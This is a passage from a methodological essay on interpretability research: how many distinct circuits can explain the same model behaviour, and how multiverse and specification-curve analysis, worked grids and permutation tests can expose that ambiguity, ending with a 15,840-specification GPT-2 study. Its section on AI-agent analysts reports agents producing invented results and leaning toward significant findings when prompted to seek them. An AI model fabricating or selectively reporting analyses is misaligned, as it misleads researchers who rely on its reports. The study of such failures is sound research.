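One experiment used networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. One of these networks computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The experiment found 85 circuits that reproduced this network's behaviour perfectly. A second search started from an algorithm and looked for activations that play the role of its variables, which gave 159 perfect matches. XOR has only four possible inputs and a researcher can test all of them, so more data would not reduce the number of candidates.

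Two explanations of a network can be incompatible even though they predict the same outputs. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so if both pass the same test on a network, the test can't show which one the network uses.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* extends the finding to GPT-2. Its search penalises edges already in an earlier circuit. On IOI, it found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges zeroed, each circuit ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt. The two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit.

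The paper concludes that the model normally performs the task through several mechanisms, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that several circuits can do the task. Each circuit's complement (all the edges outside it) contains more than 90% of the other circuit's edges but is only about 46% accurate, so the other circuit works only when the shared edges are present or interfering edges are removed. An optimised search might also have assembled a working circuit from parts that the intact model uses differently. Despite the penalty, the two circuits share 96 edges, about twice as many as two random sets of these sizes would, so they are not wholly unrelated.

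Yavuz tested whether different subsets of a group of 12 neurons could have the same effect, using two-step questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For example, a riddle about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar", and its first step has the answer "Simba". Patching in the neurons' activations from the first-step question often made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz measured the effect of patching each of the 4,096 subsets of every group. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the whole group flipped the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it alone.

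Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the original logit gap was below 4, and in 4 of 13 where it was larger, though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. The three-component example suggests why. When B's score is −1, patching any one component is enough, so there are three separate ways to flip the decision. If B's score were −2, it would take two patches, and any two pairs would share a component. The number of separate explanations would fall from three to one, even though each component's contribution stayed the same.

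### Which specifications belong together

Psychologists face the same problem when they run one analysis in many ways. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that researchers should first sort the options for each choice into equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain, and then combine results only across equivalent options. Options are equivalent if there is good reason to expect them to measure the same effect about equally well. They are non-equivalent if they measure different effects, or if one is known to be less valid or less precise. They are uncertain if there isn't enough information to decide.

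Their simulation shows that a multiverse analysis can otherwise hide a real effect. They generated data in which inflammation raises depression with a true effect of 0.20, then analysed the data in 1,216 ways, varying the measure of inflammation, the other variables in the model and the rule for outliers. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the results were significant. A reader would probably have concluded there was no robust effect.

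Del Giudice and Gangestad then removed the options they could rule out in advance, which left 12 analyses. They divided these into two groups of six because they treated it as uncertain whether fatigue is a result of depression or one of its causes. If fatigue is a result, as it was in the simulation, the analysis should not adjust for it. The six analyses that did not adjust for fatigue gave effects of 0.14 to 0.16, a little below 0.20 because the measures of inflammation were imperfect. The six that did adjust gave −0.04 to 0.01. Both causal models fit the data equally well, so the data alone could not have shown which group was right.

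The same sorting can be applied to choices in ablation experiments:

| Choice | Category | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which ACDC visits the heads in a layer | Equivalent | Run several orders and pool the results |
| Ablating a head before or after the output projection | Non-equivalent, since one is a mistake | Exclude the mistake |
| Exact or attribution patching | Non-equivalent, since one approximates the other | Use exact patching where affordable |
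| Zero or resample ablation | Non-equivalent, since they measure different effects | Report separately |
| Breaking or restoring | Non-equivalent, since they measure different effects | Report separately |
| Two carefully designed sets of corrupted prompts | Uncertain | Report separately and investigate any gap |

Sorting specifications by equivalence gives researchers a new way to bias the result, because they could classify any inconvenient specification as non-equivalent. Del Giudice and Gangestad respond that researchers must justify each classification in detail, from theory or evidence. In an ablation study, this safeguard is much stronger if the researcher writes down the classification before seeing the results.

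### Naming the procedure or surviving a change of procedure

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation method and the metric. On this view, the claim "these edges form the IOI circuit" is incomplete until it is restated as something like "these edges preserve the logit difference under mean ablation." In the compiled model, two different circuits are each correct for one baseline, which supports their conclusion.

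The prompts need to be just as specific. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes circuits found on one variant of a task, such as IOI, and tests them on other variants. The circuit was faithful on the other variant in fewer than half of the tests.

But naming the procedure is not enough to make a result useful. A researcher can describe the faulty head ablation just as precisely as the correct one. If every claim applied only to its own procedure, two studies using different procedures could never contradict each other. Most readers care about a circuit because they want to predict something outside the experiment, such as what will happen if they edit the model.

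The opposing view is that a real mechanism should still appear when the procedure changes. This is reasonable when the procedures are equivalent. For example, an edge that appears in a circuit only when ACDC visits the heads in a certain order is not good evidence about the model.

But applying the demand to all procedures would reject true claims. The head in the compiled model uses the positional edge, even though the edge has no effect under resample ablation. Head 9.9 copies the name, although breaking it has little effect. A procedure may also be too weak to test the claim. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) separates three tests of an attention head: ablating it, restoring its activations on the same prompt, and patching them into a different prompt. If restoring the activations repairs the damage from ablation, the head contributes something at those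 positions, but its activation may not make the model carry out the same computation on another prompt.

It is better to require that a claim about a mechanism predict the result of each procedure, including where the results should differ. If an edge carries only information about position, zero ablation should damage performance and resampling from the same position should not. Any other constant signal would also fit those two results, so a further test is to insert the activation from a different position, which should also damage performance. For Yavuz's 12 neurons, the results fit a constant signal that the answer depends on, but no experiment has yet identified the signal's function.

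## How a multiverse analysis is built and read

After working out which procedures address the same question, a researcher usually still has several defensible ones to choose from. A multiverse analysis runs all of them. Psychologists developed the method to expose undisclosed choices in data analysis, and it also works for experiments on model internals with a few changes.

### Origins in psychology

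A test at the 5% level should find a nonexistent effect 5% of the time, but only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated studies with no real effect and let the analyst take four common liberties, including choosing which measurement to report and checking the results partway through data collection. Each liberty alone raised the false-positive rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

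The term "multiverse analysis" dates from 2016, when a group of psychologists and statisticians reanalysed a published study of women's fertility and religiosity. The study had reported that single women were less religious on fertile days of the menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). The group listed other reasonable ways to define the fertile days, sort women by relationship status and exclude unreliable answers. These choices gave 120 versions of the dataset, only seven of which produced a significant result.

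Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, added a standard plot and a joint significance test. The plot's upper panel shows every estimate in order of size, and its lower panel marks, below each estimate, the options that produced it. They tried the method on a paper that reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Four published critiques of that paper had argued for different analyses. Five choices, such as which storms to exclude as outliers, gave 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 of the estimates were significant.

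Psychologists usually apply multiverse analysis to one fixed dataset. In an ablation experiment, the metric is the only major choice that researchers can vary without collecting new data. A different baseline or layer requires new runs, and a different set of templates requires new prompts. A multiverse analysis of model internals is therefore closer to a set of related experiments than to repeated analyses of one dataset.

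### Building the grid

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give a general procedure for multiverse analysis. For an ablation experiment, it comes to eight steps:

1. State the claim, including its expected direction and the smallest effect that would matter. Decide whether the aim is to judge the claim, to measure how much the results vary, or to find the choices responsible.
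2. List every choice and its options, drawing on published experiments and other researchers' suggestions.
3. Write down a reason for each option.
4. Remove options that would answer a different question.
5. Remove combinations that are impossible or make no sense together.
6. Fix the grid, the summaries and the rule for failed runs, and register this plan before running anything.
7. Run every remaining specification with the same code, changing only the settings.
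8. Report every result, along with whatever the plan left out and why.

For the third step, Short and colleagues suggest asking whether an option would pass peer review if it were the only one in the paper. Simonsohn and colleagues also rule out redundant options. Taking the logarithm of *x* + 1 or of *x* + 1.1 gives nearly the same result, so including both counts one analysis twice. Gaussian noise at 3.0 and 3.1 times the standard deviation of the embeddings is redundant in the same way.

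Options that work individually can be incompatible. A mean computed separately at each token position requires the positions to line up, so it doesn't suit templates of different lengths. A counterfactual baseline needs matched corrupted prompts, which some templates don't have. In the religiosity study, incompatibilities of this kind ruled out 60 of 180 combinations.

A multiverse analysis needs a rule for failed runs before the results are in, because choosing which runs to drop afterwards can bias the curve. A run can fail because it crashes, or because the full model does so badly on a template set that there is no behaviour to ablate. A good rule depends only on things the researcher can check without seeing the ablation's effect. For example, it could exclude any template set on which the full model prefers the correct name less than 90% of the time. A rule against "implausible" effects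 would tend to remove the results that count against the claim. Listing the failed runs lets readers see whether they cluster in one part of the grid.

An unregistered multiverse analysis can hide selection as well as expose it. A researcher who has seen the results can drop the options that gave inconvenient ones, and the curve of remaining results will still look thorough. Registering a single analysis prevents this kind of selection, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable analysis would have led to the same conclusion.

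### A worked grid

Suppose a researcher studying IOI in a small transformer claims that the information head H takes from the prompt helps the model give the correct name, and that removing this information lowers the model's score by at least 5%. The numbers in this example are invented. The researcher puts the metrics on a common scale by rescaling each one so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the full model scores 100. The effect is the number of points the model loses when the researcher ablates H, so a positive effect means H helps.

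The grid excludes zero ablation because it would also remove any constant part of H's output, which the claim isn't about. The grid also excludes KL divergence because it has no sign. That leaves four baselines, three metrics, five template sets and three windows. A window is the range of token positions at which the researcher ablates the head. The template sets are numbered from 1 to 5 in order of increasing model confidence in the answer.

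Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 180 specifications. They need only 60 ablation conditions, because all three metrics come from the same runs. For each option, the table gives the average effect across all specifications that use it.

| Choice | Options and average effects |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Optimal constant 6, mean 8, resample 10, counterfactual with the names swapped 16 |
| Metric | Logit difference 14, log-probability 10, probability 6 |
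| Template set | Set 1: 16, set 2: 13, set 3: 10, set 4: 7, set 5: 4 |
| Window | Final token 9, from the repeated name onwards 10, all positions 11 |

The specification curve rises from −9 to 23 without large jumps. The first 15 results are negative, the next three are zero, and the other 162 are positive. The lower panel shows that all 18 results at or below zero come from template sets 4 and 5, and that none of them uses the logit difference or the counterfactual baseline. The 24 largest results all use the counterfactual baseline.

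Averaging over baselines and windows shows where the low results come from:

| Metric | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Log-probability | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Probability | 16 | 11 | 6 | 1 | −4 |

The metrics agree where the model's confidence is low and differ by up to 16 points where it is high, because the name's probability barely changes there. That probability can even rise after the ablation if the logits of other likely words fall more than the name's logit does.

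With the logit difference, all 60 results are positive, from 7 to 23. The evidence therefore favours the narrower claim that H increases the correct name's lead over the other name. H doesn't always make the correct name more probable. The researcher arrived at the narrower claim by looking at the results, so it needs to be tested on new prompts.

### Summarising the results

The median effect is 11, and about half of the results lie between 6 and 14. The range, −9 to 23, depends on only two of the 180 specifications and tends to widen as a grid grows, so it can be misleading on its own. Ninety percent of the results are positive, but only 79% reach the 5-point minimum.

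To see which choices cause the spread, the researcher can divide up the variance of the results. Let $\bar y$ be the average of the whole grid, and let $\bar y_i$ be the average of all results that use option *i* of a choice *A* with $k_A$ options. The variance due to *A* on its own is

$$V_A = \frac{1}{k_A}\sum_i (\bar y_i - \bar y)^2$$

The four baselines have averages of 6, 8, 10 and 16. The overall average is 10, so the variance of the baseline averages is (16 + 4 + 0 + 36)/4 = 14.

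Two choices interact if the effect of one depends on the option chosen for the other. Let $\bar y_{ij}$ be the average of the results that combine option *i* of choice *A* with option *j* of choice *B*. The variance due to their interaction is

$$V_{AB} = \frac{1}{k_A k_B}\sum_{i,j}(\bar y_{ij} - \bar y_i - \bar y_j + \bar y)^2$$

The expression in brackets is a combination's average minus the average predicted from the separate effects of its two options. For probability on set 5, it is −4 − 6 − 4 + 10 = −4. Averaging its square over all 15 combinations of metric and template set gives 5.3. Three or more choices can also interact, and in a complete grid the parts of the variance due to single choices and to interactions add up to the total.

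| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Template set | 18.0 | 37% |
| Baseline | 14.0 | 29% |
| Metric | 10.7 | 22% |
| Metric and template set together | 5.3 | 11% |
| Window | 0.7 | 1% |
| Total | 48.7 | 100% |

These shares depend heavily on which options are in the grid. Removing the counterfactual baseline would reduce the share for baseline choice from 29% to 7%. The share for template sets also includes some sampling error, because each set has its own prompts. If some combinations are missing from the grid, the shares no longer add up exactly, and the researcher has to either compare options only across combinations that exist for both or fit a regression.

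### Testing the whole grid at once

The 180 results are far from independent. They all come from one head in one model. Within a template set they share the same prompts, and the three metrics share the same logits. The three windows give nearly identical results, so they triple the number of specifications but add very little information. It is therefore meaningless to treat the results as 180 independent coin flips, which would put the chance of 162 or more positive results at less than 1 in 10²⁹ if H had no effect.

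Simonsohn and colleagues get round this by rerunning the whole grid on shuffled data:

1. Choose a summary of the curve, such as the median effect.
2. Shuffle the data so that the null hypothesis is true. For the hurricanes, they reassigned the names among the storms at random. This breaks any link between names and deaths and leaves the rest of the data intact.
3. Run every specification on the shuffled data and compute the summary.
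4. Repeat many times. They used 500 shuffles.
5. Take the share of shuffles with a summary at least as extreme as the real one. This is the p-value.

Specifications overlap in the shuffled data as they do in the real data, so the test needs no formula for the overlap. Simonsohn and colleagues also applied the test to two findings from a field experiment that gave fictitious job applicants either distinctively Black names or other names. The table gives each summary with its p-value in brackets.

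| Finding | Median effect | Results with the predicted sign | Significant results with the predicted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1.63 deaths (0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (0.850) |
| Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points (below 0.002) | 90 of 90 (0.125) | 85 of 90 (below 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 points (0.030) | 79 of 90 (0.13) | 13 of 90 (0.162) |

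The middle column shows that agreement in sign can be weak evidence. Almost 99% of the hurricane results had the predicted sign, but agreement that strong was not unusual when the names were random. Even 90 out of 90 gave a p-value of 0.125, because about a quarter of the shuffles also produced 90 results with the same sign, and the test counts each tie as half. The summaries also lead to different conclusions for the third finding, so a researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

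What to shuffle in an internals experiment depends on the null hypothesis:

| Null hypothesis | What to shuffle |
|---|---|
| Ablating H doesn't change the score | Which of a prompt's two scores counts as the ablated one |
| H matters no more than other heads | Which head has the label H |
| H matters equally for two kinds of prompt | Which kind each prompt belongs to |
| The content of a patched activation doesn't matter | Which source prompt each activation comes from |

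For the first null, the researcher tosses a coin for each prompt and applies the outcome to that prompt in every specification. If prompts from one template behave alike, a single toss should cover the whole template. The model doesn't have to run again, because both scores are already stored. But rejecting a null of zero effect proves little, because it is easy to reject.

The second null is closer to what most researchers mean when they say that a head "matters", but testing it takes more computation. In a model with 144 heads, the researcher would run the grid on the other 143 as well, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/144, or 0.7%. Comparing H only with the other 11 heads in its layer would raise that minimum to 8%. Shuffling also assumes that the labels are interchangeable if the null is true, which holds for hurricane names but not for heads, because a head in the first layer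 could not have done the job of one in the last. The test is therefore better understood as a ranking of H among other heads than as a strict significance test.

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, also report concerns that the joint test's null hypothesis may not match the conclusion readers draw from the test. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to the specr software package, says the package's developers hesitated to include the test because they were unsure when it is appropriate. A small p-value shows that the curve would be surprising if no specification had a real effect, but not that every specification has one.

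### Objections and replies

Weak options can dilute a real effect, as they did in Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation. Suppose the researcher had added accuracy as a metric to the worked grid, and no ablation of H changed the model's top-ranked name. All 60 new results would be zero. The median would fall from 11 to 8 and the share of positive results from 90% to 68%, although nothing about H had changed. Defenders of the method reply that a metric unable to register the effect was never defensible and should have been removed in the third step. Rohrer and colleagues describe a political-science multiverse that had found large variation in results. A critic who fixed a clear target quantity found that many of its models were unjustified and that these had produced much of the variation.

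A second complaint is that the median gives every specification equal weight, which nobody has justified. If the researcher split the counterfactual baseline into three versions with the same results, counterfactual results would make up half of the grid instead of a quarter, and the mean effect would rise from 10 to 12. Readers also tend to assume that the most frequent result is the most likely to be correct. Short and colleagues recommend instead treating every result as possible, however rare it is in the grid, an approach that Rohrer and colleagues discuss. This avoids weights, but one unreasonable specification can then stretch the range of possible answers. A breakdown by option is safer than either approach because readers can apply their own weights.

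Researchers choose which analyses go into the grid, so two teams can build different ones. Rohrer and colleagues recount a dispute over digital technology and adolescents' well-being. One team ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that any association was small. Another team doubted some of the first team's choices and ran its own curve on the same datasets. It found a substantial negative association for girls' use of social media, which is a narrower question. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that a curve can't settle a disagreement about which analyses are valid. It can, however, separate that disagreement from a more superficial one, where two teams would accept much the same analyses but each reports a few favourable results.

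The spread of results doesn't show which one is right. If three of four baselines share a flaw, the majority is wrong. Choosing the specifications with the largest or most consistent effects doesn't solve this, because a biased measurement can produce such effects too, as Short and colleagues point out. The spread is more useful as a guide to the next experiment. In the worked grid, a researcher would learn little from testing more windows and more from measuring the model's confidence on each template, because the metrics disagree only where confidence is high.

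Rohrer and colleagues distinguish between using a multiverse to criticise a finding and using it to establish one. Criticism requires only that other researchers might plausibly have run the alternative analyses, but establishing a finding requires every specification to be sound and to address the same question, which readers can hardly check for hundreds of them. Rohrer and colleagues still value the method as a reminder that any analysis could have been different, but warn against taking it too seriously. Their view seems right for ablation experiments too, although researchers running these can usually test a conclusion drawn from the grid on new prompts, whereas a psychologist reanalysing old survey data often can't collect new data.

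### Smaller designs

Grids grow quickly, and Rohrer and colleagues note that some published multiverses include billions of models. The alternative that takes the least compute is to start from a default specification and change one choice at a time, which requires 12 specifications instead of 180 for the worked grid.

Suppose the default is mean ablation, the logit difference, template set 1 and the middle window, which gives an effect of 14. Changing the metric leaves the effect at 14, because the three metrics agree on set 1. Changing the template set lowers it to no less than 10, because the logit difference varies little between sets. All 12 results lie between 10 and 22, so the researcher would conclude that the effect is robust and the metric doesn't matter. The negative results appear only when the metric and the template set change together. One-at-a-time designs can find large separate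 effects, but they can't detect interactions.

Running a random sample of the grid does better. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest a few thousand specifications when the full set is too large. Even 40 of the 180 would estimate the mean effect with a standard error of about 1 point, and the share of positive results with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Precision depends mainly on sample size, so a much larger grid would need only slightly more runs. However, a sample is poor at finding extremes, and 40 specifications would include the lowest result only 22% of the time. The researcher should draw the sample before seeing any results and make sure each option appears about equally often.

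### Keeping the edges that recur

When each specification produces a circuit instead of a number, there is no median to report. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, scores each edge by how often it recurs. If a researcher runs *B* settings, the stability of edge *e* is

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep } e}{B}$$

Parekh applies this to attribution graphs, which map how strongly the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output. A feature is a pattern of activity that a separately trained network has learned to pick out. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it with one threshold for nodes and another for edges. Parekh prunes the same graph with several pairs of thresholds, keeps only the edges with a stability of 1, and calls the result the consensus circuit.

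The consensus is trivial if each stricter threshold setting keeps a subset of what the looser ones keep, because the edges common to all settings are then just those of the strictest. Parekh avoids this by pairing a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for edges, and the reverse. With nine such settings, the average Jaccard overlap between circuits was only 0.33 on 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 on 20 prompts in Llama-3.2-1B. Researchers who each picked one reasonable pair of thresholds would have published quite different circuits for the same prompt.

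The consensus edges carried 81% of the graph's total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. To test whether these edges also affect the output, Parekh ran 20 prompts with activations patched in from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer.

| Nodes patched | Average shift |
|---|---|
| All nodes kept by any setting | 34.2 |
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 |
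| Random nodes, same number | 6.8 |
| Nodes matched on influence, same number | 1.6 |

This is good evidence that the stable nodes matter, but there is weaker evidence that the consensus circuit summarizes the graph especially well. On 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the consensus circuit did not beat the same number of randomly chosen edges in total weight. The best single setting for each prompt, picked afterwards, did better than the consensus on 44 of the 50.

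Parekh also reports that consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union of all settings. That ratio matches an analysis with three nested settings, in which 625 edges (2.5% of the union) survived. Because the settings were nested, the consensus circuit in that analysis was small because of the strictest threshold, not because different views of the graph agreed.

Requiring unanimity also has a drawback. Adding settings can shrink the circuit but never enlarge it. If two pathways are interchangeable, and some settings keep one while the rest keep the other, the consensus contains neither. Parekh therefore also reports the edges kept by at least half of the settings but not all. The stability scores are based only on varying the pruning thresholds, so an edge with a stability of 1 could still disappear under another baseline or on differently worded prompts.

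### Grids written by AI agents

Listing and coding the options takes time, and one researcher's list reflects that researcher's habits. AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to them. The study used three datasets and four language models. A separate AI auditor checked each run for problems such as invented results, and 3,303 of 4,946 runs passed.

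Results from the approved runs still varied widely, in one dataset even in the direction of the effect. They also depended on the agents' instructions. Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, and others openly encouraged the agent to search for significant results. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the encouraging prompts. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with those prompts and 21% of the runs with the sceptical ones, which reduced the gap but did not close it. Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should include a multiverse-style report and the exact prompts.

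Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used agents to build a full specification curve on whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The curve cost about $100 to build and contains 4,392 specifications that passed an AI review. It shows negative estimates in 71% of them. Specifications that measured the number of immigrants already in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while those that measured new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than sampling did.

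Miao and colleagues also propose an "m-value" for judging a published result against such a curve. For a result $t_0$ and a randomly drawn specification with result *T*, it is

$$m = 2\min\{P(T \le t_0),\; P(T \ge t_0)\}$$

A small m-value means that few of the agents' analyses gave a result as extreme. Of the results human teams reported on the same question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the curve. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also mean that the teams had good reasons to prefer analyses that agents rarely run. The m-value gives every agent analysis equal weight, so the objection to equal weights applies to it too. Rebuilding the curve with another company's model barely changed the ranking of the human results (correlation 0.93), but both models may tend to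 produce the same kinds of analysis.

Both studies reanalyse existing data. A researcher could have agents propose and code an ablation grid in the same way, perhaps with several agents working separately to widen the list of options. But if the agents all reuse the same faulty code, such as a head ablation placed after the output projection, every specification will share the mistake and the curve may look reassuringly flat.

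## Results of a 15,840-specification analysis of GPT-2 small

In August 2026, Mahale applied multiverse analysis to circuit discovery to find out whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in the same way if they used the same software with different defensible settings. The test case was regulation, since the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation about how their systems work, and a circuit is an obvious candidate for that kind of evidence.

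### The grid

Mahale studied IOI in GPT-2 small and crossed seven choices to produce 15,840 specifications, taking every option from a published implementation. The choices include the ablation baseline, the method of corrupting prompts, the objective for scoring edges, the metric for evaluating the circuit, and a random seed with five values.

The searches used AutoCircuit, a Python library that Miller and colleagues released with their 2024 study of faithfulness. It offers seven ablation baselines:

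| Baseline | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zero |
| Resample | The activation from the corrupted prompt |
| Batch mean, all tokens | The mean over every token in the current batch of prompts |
| Batch mean, by position | The mean at each token position in the current batch |
| Clean mean | The mean at each position over all clean prompts |
| Corrupted mean | The mean at each position over all corrupted prompts |
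| Combined mean | The mean at each position over clean and corrupted prompts |

The library's "resample" option is what this report calls counterfactual ablation, because the replacement comes from a matched prompt. Five of the seven options use means and differ only in which activations they average, so some may be nearly redundant. Optimal ablation is missing because the library doesn't implement it. Mahale therefore regards the measured disagreement as a lower bound on the disagreement across all defensible choices, but adding an option can also lower disagreement.

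AutoCircuit can score each edge by attaching a mask that blends the edge's clean and ablated activations, then measuring the gradient of a chosen objective with respect to the mask. According to the library's *Mask gradient* documentation, the objective can use logits, probabilities, log-probabilities or exponentiated logits, and can compare right and wrong answers, use the right answer alone, or compute a squared error. With raw logits and the mask at zero, the method is exactly edge attribution patching. One of the seven objectives in Mahale's grid, possibly the squared-error one, did not run on IOI, the library's standard task.

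Mahale registered the analysis plan as a timestamped entry in a public code repository before starting the main runs. The plan fixed the grid, the rule for choosing a circuit's size and the thresholds for judging the hypotheses.

### From a circuit to a claim

Mahale wrote a program that converts each circuit into a short structured statement of the kind a company might file. The statement records roughly where in the model the behaviour takes place and how large the circuit is. Mahale compares these statements rather than individual edges, because two circuits almost never contain exactly the same edges. The program doesn't use a language model, so the same circuit always produces the same statement.

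The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications drawn at random produce different claims. If $N$ specifications produce a claim and $n_c$ of them produce claim $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

The flip rate is the share of pairs of specifications that produce different claims. Ten specifications form 45 pairs. If they produce four different claims, with counts of 4, 3, 2 and 1, those claims account for 6, 3, 1 and 0 agreeing pairs. The other 35 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 35/45, or 78%. The modal share, the share of specifications that produce the most common claim, is 40%.

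Mahale calls a claim "filable" at a tolerance α if its modal share is at least 1 − α. At a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of the specifications must produce the same claim.

### How often the claims disagree

Only 7,561 of the 15,840 specifications produced a claim. Of the 28.6 million pairs they form, 73.2% disagree. The most common claim came from 41.1% of these specifications, so it could be filed only with a tolerance of about 59%. One of the two most common claims places the behaviour in early layers, and the other places it in late layers.

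The 95% interval for the flip rate, 72.5% to 73.8%, is narrow because there are 15,840 specifications. It doesn't cover the uncertainty from testing one model on one task, or from the choice of options in the grid.

The metric was the most influential single choice, but 59.4% of pairs of specifications with the same metric still disagreed. Fixing the circuit's size had a much larger effect than fixing the metric. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the claim, the flip rate fell to 27.1% (25.5% to 28.6%), which was still above the registered threshold.

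The ablation baseline and the method of corruption had the most influence on the size of the circuit, while the metric had the most influence on the claim. These can differ because size is a number and a claim is a category. Suppose a program labels circuits above 100 edges "large". Changing the baseline might double a circuit from 5,000 to 10,000 edges without changing its label, while changing the metric might move a circuit from 90 to 110 edges and change the label. An analyst who standardised only the choices with the largest effect on edge counts would therefore miss the choice that most affects the claim.

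### Disagreement between circuits of different sizes

Circuit size was an outcome of the analysis rather than one of the seven choices. For each specification, the threshold rule selected one of ten sizes between 10 and 10,000 edges. The table gives the flip rate within each size, next to the rate for randomly drawn circuits of that size.

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
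|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 489 | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

These counts imply that only about 21% of all pairs have the same size. Pairs of different sizes disagree about 85% of the time and account for more than 90% of the disagreement. The overall figure of 73.2% therefore mostly reflects how widely the circuits vary in size. That variation is a problem for an analyst who has to report a size, but it is weak evidence that the searches found different mechanisms, because a small circuit could be the core of a large one.

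The fixed-size figure of about 27%, by contrast, makes the claims look more stable than most of the informative ones are. The average counts every pair equally, so it depends mainly on the two sizes with the most specifications. Circuits of 10,000 edges supply 36% of the equal-sized pairs and never disagree, but each contains nearly a third of the model's edges, so it can't locate the behaviour very specifically. Without the 5,000-edge and 10,000-edge circuits, equal-sized pairs disagree about 45% of the time. This is the study's strongest evidence that defensible settings lead to different accounts of where the behaviour takes place.

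Mahale also reports a median Jaccard overlap of 4% between the circuits' edges and calls the circuits nearly disjoint. Differences in circuit size alone could produce a figure that low, because the overlap can't exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's. For example, a 10-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1% with it.

Given that limit and the sizes in the table, the median overlap across all pairs would be only 5% even if every smaller circuit were wholly contained in every larger one and all circuits of the same size were identical. Random circuits of these sizes would have a median below 0.2%. If Mahale took the median over all pairs, 4% is close to the maximum and far above chance, which suggests that the circuits are largely nested. Containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one, is a better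 measure for circuits of such different sizes.

### Discarded specifications and weak circuits

In the grid, 52.3% of specifications produced no claim. Mahale fixed the rule that excluded them in advance and didn't repair any specification that failed it. But the rule removed far more specifications under some options than others, and some metrics are over-represented among those that remain. This makes the effect of the metric harder to isolate. If the remaining specifications for one metric mostly use zero ablation and those for another mostly use mean ablation, comparing the two metrics also compares the two baselines.

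The most common claim accounts for 41.1% of the specifications that survived the discards, but about 20% of all 15,840 planned specifications. Among all planned specifications, the most common outcome is no claim. An analyst who got no claim would probably change the settings and try again, so the 41.1% figure may be closer to what a reader of published results would see. Neither figure describes what careful analysts would do, because they wouldn't pick settings at random.

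Some surviving circuits also perform very poorly. Average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 depending on circuit size. IOI has two candidate names, so 0.51 is about chance, whereas the full model almost always prefers the correct name. Settings that are each reasonable, and even taken from published implementations, can therefore combine to produce a circuit that hardly anyone would accept as an explanation of how the model succeeds.

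The 10-edge circuits are the most likely to be this weak, and they make up a third of the surviving specifications. Requiring a minimum accuracy would have removed the worst of them, but a strict minimum would leave mostly large circuits, and at 5,000 edges and above, all circuits of the same size produce the same claim. Circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges may be the most useful test, because they are large enough that they might work but still produce different claims. Their flip rates are 43% to 57%, but they account for only 928 (12%) of the surviving specifications.

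### Why the comparison with random circuits reverses

A flip rate needs a baseline, because even arbitrary circuits will sometimes produce the same claim. Mahale drew 1,000 random versions of the multiverse, each time replacing the edges of every discovered circuit with random ones and keeping the circuit's size the same.

Across all pairs, the discovered circuits were less stable than the random ones, with a flip rate of 73.2% compared with 67.7%. Among pairs of equal size, they were more stable, at 27.5% compared with 42.3%. (These figures keep size in the claim. Without it, they are 27.1% and 38.2%.)

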